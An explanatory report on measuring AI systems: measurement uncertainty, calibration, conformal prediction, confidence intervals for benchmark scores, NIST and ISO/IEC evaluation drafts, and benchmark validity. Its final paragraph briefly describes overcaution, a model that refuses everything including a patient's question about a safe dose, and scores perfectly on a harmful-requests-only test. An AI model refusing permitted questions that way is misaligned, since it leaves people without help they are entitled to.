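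A nurse using the tool wants to know how far to trust its rating of one patient, which is different from how accurate the tool is on average. People confuse the two kinds of uncertainty because both often appear as a percentage. A test on 100,000 patients would establish the tool's average accuracy to within a quarter of a percentage point, but the nurse still would not know which fifth of the ratings were wrong.

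### What measurement science means by uncertainty

Metrology, the science of measurement, had a similar problem in the 1970s. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures surveyed national laboratories, and almost all of the 21 that replied wanted a common way to express uncertainty, but they did not agree on a method. In 1993, ISO, IEC and five other organisations prepared the resulting *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, or GUM.

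The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology now maintains the GUM. The main text, JCGM (2008), defines uncertainty as a parameter that characterises "the dispersion of the values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand", the quantity someone intends to measure. The entry for *measurement uncertainty* in the current international vocabulary adds that the dispersion depends on the information used. Two laboratories can therefore correctly state different uncertainties for the same steel bar if one knows more about its instruments than the other.

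Uncertainty differs from error. A score of 80% may exactly equal a model's true accuracy, but the tester cannot know this and still has to state a margin.

The GUM allows two ways of estimating a component of uncertainty. A Type A evaluation uses statistics from repeated observations, and a Type B evaluation uses other information, such as a calibration certificate or experience with the instrument. Both produce a standard deviation, so a laboratory can combine the components. If they are independent, it adds the squares of their standard deviations and takes the square root. It then multiplies the result by a coverage factor, usually between 2 and 3, to get an interval that should contain most of the plausible values.

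Much of this carries over to AI. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), the introduction to the series, accepts that a measurement can be a computation and that the thing measured can be virtual, so running a benchmark can count as a measurement. The tester then has to define the measurand, the quantity being measured. The GUM gives the example of a steel bar about a metre long, whose temperature must be specified if its length is measured to the nearest micrometre but not if it is measured to the nearest millimetre. "Mathematical ability" is a poorly defined measurand for a language model, because the score may depend on how long the model can reason, how many attempts it gets and whether it can use a calculator.

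The GUM works less well for classifiers. In *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) explain that it deals with quantities, whereas a classifier's output is a category. Unlike a blood pressure reading, the label "atrial fibrillation" (a type of irregular heartbeat) cannot have a standard deviation. The researchers, most of them from the United Kingdom's National Physical Laboratory, propose basing the uncertainty on the probability of each possible class. This would extend the GUM to classifiers without changing its basic approach.

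### Why a single prediction is uncertain

*Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026), from a European metrology project, shows why the user of a prediction needs to know its uncertainty. It deals with models that interpret pulse signals from optical sensors such as those in smartwatches. Suppose a doctor treats patients whose systolic blood pressure is above 140, and a watch reports 146. If the 95% interval is 142 to 150, the doctor can be confident that the patient is above the limit. If it is 134 to 158, a second measurement with a better instrument makes more sense.

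Bilson and colleagues list five sources of uncertainty in a classifier's prediction. The table applies them to a watch that detects atrial fibrillation.

| Source | Example | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Some recordings have the wrong diagnosis | Better labels |
| Overlap between classes | Harmless extra heartbeats produce a similar signal | Another input, such as an electrocardiogram |
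| Choice of model | Two networks with equal test scores disagree about this person | More comparison tests |
| Model parameters | Few training recordings come from people over 80 | More recordings from that group |
| New input | The watch strap is loose | Better contact with the skin |

Researchers often simplify such lists to two types of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or overlap in the data, and more training examples of the same kind do not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more or better data can reduce. The boundary between the two depends on the system's design. Overlap between two heart rhythms is aleatoric for a watch with only an optical sensor, but adding an electrical sensor may separate the rhythms.

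One way to distinguish the two types of uncertainty is to train several models and compare their answers. Suppose five models estimate one person's probability of atrial fibrillation at 50%, 52%, 48%, 51% and 49%, and another person's at 5%, 90%, 20%, 95% and 40%. Both sets average 50%. The first person's signal is probably ambiguous, while the models' disagreement about the second person suggests that they have learned too little about similar people. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models trained on the same data can all have learned too little about the same people.

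Training five large networks takes a lot of computation. In their own study of atrial fibrillation, Bilson and colleagues use a method that takes less, Monte Carlo dropout. It runs one network many times with different parts switched off at random and measures how much the answers vary. The variation reflects uncertainty from both the data and the model, but the method does not model the five sources separately. In a second study, on classifying land from satellite data, they use a simpler statistical model that explicitly covers four of the five. To use it, they have to assume that the data in each class follow a particular distribution.

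### Calibration

A probability helps the user only if it is roughly right. A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. The table shows invented results for a program that gave 1,000 yes-or-no answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Observed accuracy | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 116 | 58% | 2 |
| 70% | 200 | 130 | 65% | 5 |
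| 80% | 200 | 144 | 72% | 8 |
| 90% | 200 | 156 | 78% | 12 |
| 99% | 200 | 174 | 87% | 12 |

This program is overconfident, especially when users are most likely to rely on it. At 99% confidence, a user would expect 2 wrong answers in 200, but there are 26. The gap at 60% could be due to chance, because 200 answers give a margin of about ±7 points, but the 12-point gaps are very unlikely to be.

A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each row. Here it is 7.8 points. A low calibration error does not make a model useful. The program is right 72% of the time overall, so if it gave every answer with 72% confidence, its calibration error would be zero, but users could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

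Developers can often improve calibration without retraining the model. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant, chosen using data held out from training. For a yes-or-no answer, a constant of 2 replaces the odds with their square root. Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. Confidence of 99% becomes 91%. In the example, this halves the calibration error to 3.9 points. The program's answers stay the same, and so does their order from most to least confident.

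Confidence is one way to summarise a set of class probabilities. *Extending confidence calibration to generalised measures of variation* (2026), from the same metrology project as the guide by Harris and colleagues, extends calibration to other measures of how widely the probabilities spread. For a numerical prediction such as blood pressure, a tester can check how often the stated intervals contain the true value and how wide they are. Width matters because an interval from 0 to 300 would contain every patient's blood pressure but be too wide to be useful.

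Language models need the same checks. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, notes that generative AI has no guarantee of correctness by default. A chatbot's statement that it is "90% sure" is also generated text, so it isn't guaranteed to be correct either. A tester can collect several hundred such statements, check whether the answers were correct, and draw up the same table.

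### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a list of possible answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. Harris and colleagues class it as model-independent, because it needs only a model's outputs and can be added to almost any model. For a triage tool and a target of 90%, a simple version has four steps:

1. The developer sets aside 99 patients whose correct rating is known and whose data it did not use for training.
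2. For each patient, it subtracts the probability that the tool gave the correct rating from 1. A high score means that the tool considered the correct rating unlikely.
3. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cutoff. Suppose this is 0.85.
4. For each new patient, the tool lists every rating with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15%.

If the tool gives a new patient probabilities of 90% for "urgent", 8% for "soon" and 2% for "can wait", the list contains only "urgent". If the probabilities are 48%, 42% and 10%, it contains both "urgent" and "soon", and a nurse has to decide between them.

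If the new patient is like the other 99, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score does not exceed the cutoff in 90 of those places, which guarantees that the list contains the correct rating at least 90% of the time. In general, with n patients set aside and an accepted failure rate of α, the cutoff is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The proof does not require an accurate or well-calibrated model, although a poor model produces longer lists.

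The proof depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the old and new cases were equally likely to have arrived in any order. This assumption fails if the hospital starts admitting patients from a new care home, a flu epidemic begins, or staff change how they record symptoms. The tool would still produce lists, but the 90% guarantee would no longer hold.

The guarantee is also an average. If the lists contain the correct rating for 95% of younger patients and 70% of elderly ones, and a fifth of the patients are elderly, the overall rate is still 90%. The developer can choose a separate cutoff for each group if each has enough patients. The rate for a particular installed tool can also be a few points above or below 90%, depending on which 99 patients happened to be chosen.

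Free text is harder because it has no fixed list of classes. A developer can have a language model generate several candidate answers and select from them, but the selection cannot include the correct answer if the model never generated it.

### The margin around a test score

For test scores, the basic reference is a paper by Evan Miller of Anthropic. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats an evaluation as an experiment whose questions are a random sample from a much larger, unseen collection. The score estimates how well the model would do on the whole collection. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of the score is:

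SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of an 80% score on 500 questions is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives 80% ± 3.5 points. If the tester repeated the procedure many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy.

The hospital's triage tool therefore has an interval of 76.5% to 83.5%, which includes values below the required 78%. The hospital could require the whole interval to lie above 78%. A tool that scores 80% would then need a test on about 1,540 patients to qualify. This rule protects patients and makes the supplier pay for the extra testing, which it can also avoid by building a better tool.

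The formula fails at extreme scores. If a model passes all 30 of its safety tests, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. A model that fails 9.5% of the time would still pass all 30 about once in 20 attempts. Small tests with perfect scores need an exact calculation instead.

### Questions that come in groups

Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate one problem into several languages. A model that misunderstands the passage is likely to get several of the questions wrong, so each answer adds less information than an independent one would. For groups of equal size m, with a correlation of ρ between answers in the same group, the standard error becomes:

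SE for groups = SE × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the 500 questions come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the multiplier is √3 and the margin grows from ±3.5 to ±6.1 points, the same as for 167 independent questions. Miller gives a formula that also works for groups of different sizes. It adds up how much the scores within each group vary together, so the tester does not have to estimate the correlation separately.

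Miller tested Anthropic models on three benchmarks and compared the two standard errors. The last column below is an approximate conversion of the ratio between them.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | SE ignoring groups | SE with groups | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 1,000 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 2,900 |
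| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise score. A report that states only the number of questions can therefore mislead readers, and Miller recommends stating the number of groups too. Meta's Llama 3 report was unusual in including confidence intervals, but Miller concludes that the intervals for reading comprehension were probably too narrow because Meta did not account for the groups.

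### Asking the same question again

Language models can give different answers to the same question, which adds random variation to their scores. Testers can reduce this variation by asking each question several times and averaging the results. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

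When a test asks each question several times, the tester must calculate the standard error from the average for each question, not from all the answers pooled together. *scBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that analyse gene activity in single cells, runs each of its 394 tasks three times, averages the three results and correctly treats the 394 averages as the observations. Treating all 1,182 results as independent could make the confidence interval far too narrow, because three attempts at one task provide little information about other tasks.

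Some testers make a model's answers more predictable by lowering its sampling temperature, which controls the randomness in its choice of words. Miller advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at that setting. At a lower temperature, a model may always get a question right that it would otherwise answer correctly 60% of the time, and never get one right that it would otherwise answer correctly 40% of the time. Its answers to each question stop varying, but its scores differ more from question to question, so the margin of error can grow and the average score can shift.

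### Comparing two models

Suppose model A scores 83% and model B scores 80% on the same 500 independent questions. Treating the two scores as separate experiments gives a difference of 3 ± 4.8 points. This ignores useful information, because many of the questions are probably easy for both models.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 375 | 40 |
| A wrong | 25 | 60 |

The models differ on only 65 of the 500 questions. Miller's paired method scores each question as +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise, and calculates the standard error of those 500 differences, which is 1.6 points. The estimated difference is 3 ± 3.2 points, an interval a third narrower than before, with no extra test questions.

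The interval runs from −0.2 to 6.2 points, so it still just includes zero. The McNemar test in TS 4213 leads to the same conclusion. If the models were equally good, 65 disagreements would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 25 about one time in 12. A is probably better, but claiming that it "beats" B would overstate the evidence. Buyers can do the paired calculation only if suppliers publish the result for each question, or at least the number of questions on which the models disagree.

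A tester can also work out in advance how many questions a comparison needs. With the same rate of disagreement, a test would need about 1,130 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. Miller calculates 969 under different assumptions and suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000 questions. In another of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. That minimum would fall to under 8 points if each model answered every question ten times.

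This target is hard to meet for agent benchmarks, where a single task can take hours and an expert may need days to write it. A small test can still reveal large differences between models, but it is unreliable when developers use it to rank models that are two points apart.

### Two meanings of accuracy in NIST AI 800-3

Miller's method assumes that the reader cares about questions that are not in the test. NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), makes this choice explicit. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on all the questions that could have been in the set.

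The difference is clearest for two imaginary models that both average 80% on 500 questions. One always gets the same 400 right, while the other has an 80% chance of getting each question right. The table shows the margins after ten runs.

| | Same 400 right every time | 80% chance on every question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | No uncertainty | ±1.1 points |
| Generalized accuracy | ±3.5 points | ±1.1 points |

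A single run could not show a difference between these models. More runs make both figures more precise for the inconsistent model but not for the consistent one, whose generalized accuracy depends on which questions happened to be in the test.

According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the document, real benchmarks show both patterns. A group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models answered each question more consistently across repeated runs, but their performance varied more from question to question. Repeated runs are therefore more useful for the logic task, and new questions for the table task.

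Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a technique common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, it gives each language model a capability and each question a difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = capability − difficulty

Here p is the probability of a correct answer. A model with a capability of 1.4 has an 80% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 35% chance on one of difficulty 2. The method treats the difficulties as a sample from a wider distribution, which it estimates from all the models' results.

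The team applied this to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the accuracy estimates were similar to simple averages, but the intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower. The statistical model also estimated each question's difficulty. Chemistry questions were especially hard for the language models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to the models' results. Evaluators can use such estimates to find questions that may be faulty.

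The narrower intervals depend on more assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of question difficulties. NIST acknowledges this and notes that the method provides ways to check some of them. A more basic objection, which also applies to Miller's approach, is that nobody draws benchmark questions at random from a defined collection. People write them, and often keep the ones that current models fail. This leaves the measurand, performance on "similar questions", vaguely defined, which limits how meaningful the interval is.

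A developer checking whether an update has damaged performance on a fixed set of tasks needs benchmark accuracy, while a buyer, whose tasks will be new, needs generalized accuracy, which usually has a wider interval.

### The planned ISO/IEC specification

SC 42 plans a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 25223, on quantifying uncertainty in AI systems. BSI published the proposal for comment as *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*. It covers terminology, methods and requirements for every stage of a system's life.

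The proposal gives safety as its main reason. Training data often cannot represent every situation in which people will use a system, and good estimates of uncertainty can help a monitor recognise unfamiliar situations while the system is running. A car could then slow down, for example, when it fails to recognise a road sign. The proposal also argues that the research is ready for wider use but that companies lack a standard to help them apply it. It lists nine related ISO/IEC documents, published or in development, none of which deals with the subject in detail.

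The planned contents closely resemble those of DIN's *Uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2024), a German specification also known as DIN SPEC 92005. Both cover terms, sources of uncertainty, applications, methods and requirements, in that order, with use cases in an annex. The German document probably served as a model. Its requirements cover subjects such as calibration, overconfidence and whether people can understand the results, and its use cases are drone landing and traffic sign recognition. Fraunhofer IESE, a research institute that helped write it, says it is available for free.

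SC 42 registered the project on 6 August 2024. According to DIN's project entry of the same title, it belongs to a joint working group on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a system working correctly. On 22 June 2026, ISO still listed it at stage 20.00, the start of the preparatory stage, when a committee has registered a project but has not begun its formal study of a working draft. Under the 36-month limit in the *Directives*, the project would have until August 2027 to reach the approval stage.

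A related ISO/IEC specification, *Reliability assessment of AI systems*, is slightly further along, and study of a working draft began on 27 May 2026. It will cover reliability metrics and how to assess them statistically.

TS 25223 may not settle how to report test scores even when SC 42 finishes it, because the proposal and the German document both deal mainly with the uncertainty of a system's outputs. SC 42 could instead use its revision of TS 4213 to add the missing procedure for calculating an interval around a model's score, using formulas that statisticians have known for decades.

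### What an interval leaves out

A confidence interval covers only the sources of variation that the tester measured or estimated. In *scBench*, all three runs of a task use the same prompt, data and supporting software, so the interval reflects the choice of tasks and the randomness of the model's answers. It does not show how much the score would change if someone reworded the prompts.

A tester can account for a known source of error without repeating the test. Suppose earlier checks suggest that wrong answer keys could move the 80% score by up to 2 points in either direction, with every value in that range equally likely. The GUM's Type B method converts this range to a standard uncertainty of 2/√3, or about 1.2 points. Combining this with the 1.8 points from sampling widens the margin from ±3.5 to ±4.2 points.

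JCGM states that an evaluation of uncertainty cannot account for a systematic effect that nobody has recognised. A common example is contamination, where test questions have leaked into a model's training data. If 100 of the 500 questions leaked and the model gets all of them right, but only 300 of the other 400, it scores 80%. Its accuracy on unfamiliar questions is 75%, which is below the interval of 76.5% to 83.5%. Secret test questions reduce this risk, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has launched a programme that evaluates models on blind datasets.

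Even test questions that are secret and correct can be unsuitable for the buyer. JCGM lists unrepresentative samples among the sources of uncertainty. As with the face classifiers in *Gender Shades*, the overall score depends on who is in the test set. If the triage tool is right for 82% of patients under 75 and 62% of older ones, it scores 80% in a city hospital where a tenth of the patients are over 75, but 74% in a rural one where two fifths are.

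With 5,000 patients from the city hospital, the triage test's margin of error would shrink to ±1.1 points, but its score would still be six points too high for the rural hospital. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) similarly argues that adding tasks does not always fix a leaderboard for AI agents.

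## Test methods and evaluation reports for language models (2024 to 2026)

Two testers can give the same language model the same 500 questions and publish scores that differ by more than the margin of error. The margin accounts only for chance, but testers also choose how to word the questions, which tools the model can use and how to mark the answers. Testers have fewer of these choices with a classifier because it picks from a fixed list of classes, while a language model writes free text and, as an agent, can also run programs or search the web.

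### Why one model gets several scores

| Choice | Two ways to run the same test | Why the score can change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | "Answer with one letter", or "explain your reasoning, then answer" | The second prompt lets the model work through the problem first |
| Sampling | Always take the likeliest next word, or draw at random | Random draws can give a different answer each time |
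| Tools | None, or a calculator and web search | The model can calculate reliably, or find the answer online |
| Attempts | One, or the best of several | Extra attempts give the model more chances |
| Effort setting | Short or long reasoning | Longer reasoning often helps with hard problems |
| Grader | Exact text match, a person or another model | A strict grader can reject a correct answer in unexpected words |

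Anthropic published two scores for Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench Verified when it launched the model in May 2025. The benchmark has 500 tasks from real open-source software. In each task, the model receives a report of a fault or a missing feature, and automated tests check its changes. The model completed 72.7% of the tasks in the standard run. In the other run, Anthropic had it try each task several times, discarded attempts that broke the software's existing tests, and used a scoring model to choose among the rest, which raised the score to 80.2%. The 7.5-point difference was about twice the model's 3.6-point lead over OpenAI's o3 in Anthropic's own comparison.

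Testers can also leave out tasks. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it reported 54.6% on the same benchmark but omitted 23 tasks that would not run on its computers. Counting those as failures lowers the score to 52.1%.

The effect of extra attempts depends on whether a model always fails on the same tasks. Suppose models A and B both score 70% with a single attempt. A always completes the same 70 of 100 tasks, while B has a 70% chance of completing each task on any attempt. With five attempts, B completes 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%, of the tasks at least once, but only 0.7⁵, or 17%, every time. For A, both figures stay at 70%. A programmer who can check five drafts and keep the best would prefer B, while a hospital that acts on every answer would prefer A because it can find out which tasks A fails and avoid using it for them.

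Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while consistency and the other aspects of reliability improved only slightly. The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. Agents built on these models often coped well with real faults, such as a service that failed to respond, but could fail when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning. The researchers describe these findings as preliminary because they used few benchmarks.

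The grader's effect is easy to calculate. If it accepts a share *a* of the correct answers and a share *b* of the wrong ones, a model with a true accuracy of *p* gets this score:

score = a × p + b × (1 − p)

Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions correctly. An exact-match grader that accepts 85% of correct answers and no wrong ones would score it at 59.5%. A lenient language model used as the grader, accepting 98% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones, would score the same answers at 73.1%, which is 13.6 points higher.

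If people mark a sample of the answers, the tester can estimate *a* and *b* and work back to the true accuracy:

p = (score − b) / (a − b)

The sample should include answers from every model in the comparison, because a grader may be more lenient towards one model's style than another's.

### From objective to report in NIST AI 800-2

On 30 January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. CAISI took comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or test AI. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that NIST considers automated benchmarks best for structured tasks with stable, verifiable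 answers. They work less well for subjective judgements, changing conditions and tasks that a person and a model do together.

The draft has three parts, on choosing a test, running it and reporting the results. The table applies the main steps to an invented example in which a hospital wants to compare two chatbots that answer patients' questions about medicines.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Define the objective | Find out which chatbot gives fewer wrong answers about doses |
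| Select benchmarks | Note that a pharmacy exam is only a proxy for patients' questions |
| Design the protocol | Use patients' own wording, turn off web search and ask each question five times |
| Run the test and track the results | Record the version of each chatbot and the settings of every run |
| Debug | Discover that the grader rejects "0.5 g" when the answer key has "500 mg" |
| Analyse | Calculate a margin of error for the difference |
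| Share details and data | Publish the settings, the totals and the result for each question |
| Make qualified claims | Write "fewer dosing errors on these questions", not "safer" |

Setting the objective before choosing a benchmark matters because a tester who picks the benchmark first will be tempted to change the objective to fit it. For example, a hospital that already has a pharmacy exam could easily end up testing a model's knowledge of pharmacology, when its patients mostly need to know what to do after missing a tablet.

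Among the draft's principles for designing the protocol, comparability between models can conflict with performance optimisation, which means getting the best out of each model. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide that builds on the NIST draft, offers a way to decide between them. It was written by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which consists of government institutes and similar bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The network completed the guide in July 2026, according to a post by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

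The network recommends always using the same scoring rules and graders for every model, but whether to use the same prompts depends on the objective. If a hospital is choosing between two chatbots and will use one fixed prompt, the test should use that prompt for both. If a government wants to know whether a model could help attack a computer network, testers should adapt the prompt to the model, because a poorly suited prompt would lead them to underestimate the danger.

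Adapting the prompt can also inflate a score. If a tester tries 20 equally good prompts, and chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will on average be almost 2 points too high. The network therefore recommends recording every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A tester can also choose the prompt on one set of questions and measure the score on another.

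NIST emphasizes internet access because a model that can search the web may find the benchmark's answers there. Reports also need to note higher effort settings, since a buyer may not want to pay for the computation behind the published score.

### What NIST wants evaluators to disclose

A report that followed the draft would give the protocol settings and a confidence interval or standard error. The draft also suggests "reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". Item-level results are the outcomes for each question, which readers need to make a paired comparison of two models. NIST lists releasing transcripts, which are full records of what a model wrote and did, as an emerging practice.

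Researchers at Princeton University used a language model to check transcripts from τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, against a set of rules. The most common violation for all the models was an incorrect charge or refund. In a total score, these failures would have counted the same as a harmless formatting mistake in an answer.

They also found errors in the benchmark's own grading. The errors especially distorted measures of calibration, because an agent that was confident and correct looked overconfident when the answer key was wrong. When the researchers counted only the tasks they had verified, almost all the agents scored better on calibration. They want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

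Civil rights groups raised a different objection in the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations. The alliance had tested whether language models that recommended homes steered buyers towards different areas by race. Automated scoring missed invented content and faults in the prompt templates, which staff found only by checking the raw data by hand. The alliance also warns that a developer may withdraw the model used as grader, which would break the evaluation.

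The organisations want evaluations in areas such as housing, lending and employment to include explicit tests for discrimination. This criticism applies mainly to the first step, because an evaluator who never names discrimination as an objective can carry out every other step perfectly and still miss it. NIST cannot make voluntary guidance compulsory, but it could easily add discrimination to its examples of objectives.

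The draft's optional wording is a bigger weakness for buyers. A supplier can "consider" publishing item-level results, decide against it and still claim to follow the guidance. Unlike item-level results, settings take only a few lines to report and reveal no secret questions, so NIST could reasonably recommend publishing them in every case.

### NIST's plan for a general testing standard

AI 800-2 covers one kind of test, but NIST is also preparing a more general text on testing, evaluation, verification and validation as one of its two zero drafts. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. A chatbot for patients could answer within two seconds, as its specification requires, and still be useless to them because its answers are too technical.

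On 30 July 2026, NIST still listed the testing draft as an outline. The draft would give organisations a general framework for planning tests around their own requirements and the limits of the available methods. NIST's *Outline* puts specific methods in an appendix, because they vary widely and some are immature, and invites reviewers to suggest other arrangements.

This choice would help the text last, but two laboratories could both follow a general framework and still give the same model different prompts, tools and numbers of attempts. Their reports might be better organised, but their scores might not be comparable.

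NIST has also published more drafts on evaluation. In August, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a four-stage method for combining several tests into one assessment. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft for comment until 22 February. Uplift studies compare how well people perform a task with AI and with a conventional aid such as an internet search, so they need human participants as well as a benchmark.

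### The ISO/IEC testing series

SC 42 is writing its own series on testing AI (ISO/IEC 42119) and two related documents. The table lists their stages in ISO's catalogue on 22 June 2026.

| Document | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in November 2025 |
| TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation analysis | Second draft registered for the approval stage |
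| TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Project registered, no working draft under formal study |
| TS 42119-8 | Quality of text-to-text systems that use generative AI | Project registered, no working draft under formal study |
| ISO/IEC 42102 | Framework for characterising AI methods and capabilities | Enquiry ballot under way |
| TR 42106 | Overview of benchmarking for different quality characteristics | In publication |

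The published part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025) adapts an older series on software testing, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. SC 42 and the committee on software engineering wrote it jointly. Testers first identify what could go wrong, then choose tests that address those risks. They can test a component, the connections between components or the whole system, and can use specialist tests for data and models.

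For the triage tool, one risk is that nurses entered the wrong urgency for some patients in the training data. A data quality test could compare a sample of those ratings with the patients' later diagnoses. The incoming data may also drift, so a hospital could repeat the model test every few months on recent patients. Both tests require people to identify the risks beforehand, so a poor list of risks leads to poor tests.

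The specification also notes that "ground truth" labels may not match the real world. In language model tests, a wrong answer key can make a good answer look like a failure.

Part 7 will give guidance on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and is meant to apply to any AI technology. Part 8 is the most relevant to comparing chatbots and will contain requirements. But in June 2026 it was at the start of its development, so testers of language models had only the overview and general software standards. A separate draft standard on evaluating natural language processing, ISO/IEC 23282, had completed a round of committee comments. IEEE's P3419 project covers some of the same topics.

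ISO/IEC 42102 would be an international standard with a common framework for describing what an AI system can do and how it does it. As a technical report, TR 42106 will only explain approaches to benchmarking.

### Reporting formats from researchers

Researchers have worked faster, producing narrower documents. STREAM, published in August 2025, is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It covers the threat a test relates to, how the test was built and scored, the attempts to bring out the model's full ability, the results, the baselines for comparison and the developer's interpretation.

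Evaluation reports need human baselines. If a model scored 40% on questions about problems in a virus laboratory, that would be alarming if specialists averaged 22%, but much less so if they averaged 80%. Outsiders cannot judge a developer's conclusion that the model is safe to release if the developer reports only the model's score.

STREAM applies to the reports that developers publish with new models, often called system cards. Readers can use its criteria to grade how completely a report describes an evaluation, but the grade does not measure how dangerous the model is. STREAM does not resolve the problem that some details of a weapons test could help an attacker. Developers have good reason to withhold those details, but not the number of questions or the model's settings.

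Many evaluation results are recorded in incompatible formats. Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition of researchers, stores them in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read. Each record identifies the model, the source of the result, the metric, the score and the settings for generating answers. An additional file can hold the result for each question.

With such records, a buyer could list only the scores that models achieved without web search, or separate results on the full MATH benchmark from those on MATH-500, a selection of 500 of its questions. An ordinary leaderboard can list both under the same name. Records of old results will still have gaps where the original testers never published their settings.

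The formats are useful only if developers release enough information to fill them in. Ghosh (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, argues that private methods, code and data make evaluations harder for others to check or build on. A shared format makes missing information easier to spot, which puts some pressure on developers to provide it.

### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim to

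An evaluation report can be complete even if the test it describes has low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. For example, a set of mathematical word problems may be labelled a test of reasoning, but a model can fail it by misreading a sentence or writing the answer in the wrong format, and can pass it because it has memorized similar problems.

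*Measuring what Matters* (2025) is the largest review of this problem. A team of 29 experts examined 445 language model benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They used a common codebook to record how each benchmark defined the phenomenon it measured, which tasks and metrics it used, and what claims its creators made based on the results.

About half of the benchmarks had vague or contested definitions of what they measured. Only 16% compared models using statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, which help readers judge whether a small lead is more than luck.

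The review makes eight recommendations for benchmark creators. They should define the phenomenon they want to measure, measure nothing else, choose representative data and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors and justify the claim that the test is valid. Most of this overlaps with the NIST draft, but NIST advises people who select and run benchmarks, and many problems arise earlier, when the questions are written.

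The review is good evidence about published research benchmarks, but weaker evidence about the private tests that AI companies run before a release, which may be better or worse. Validity is just as hard to establish for private tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means only that it scored better on evaluations that someone built. For instance, a test made up only of harmful requests would give a perfect score to a model that refuses everything, including a patient's question about a safe dose.

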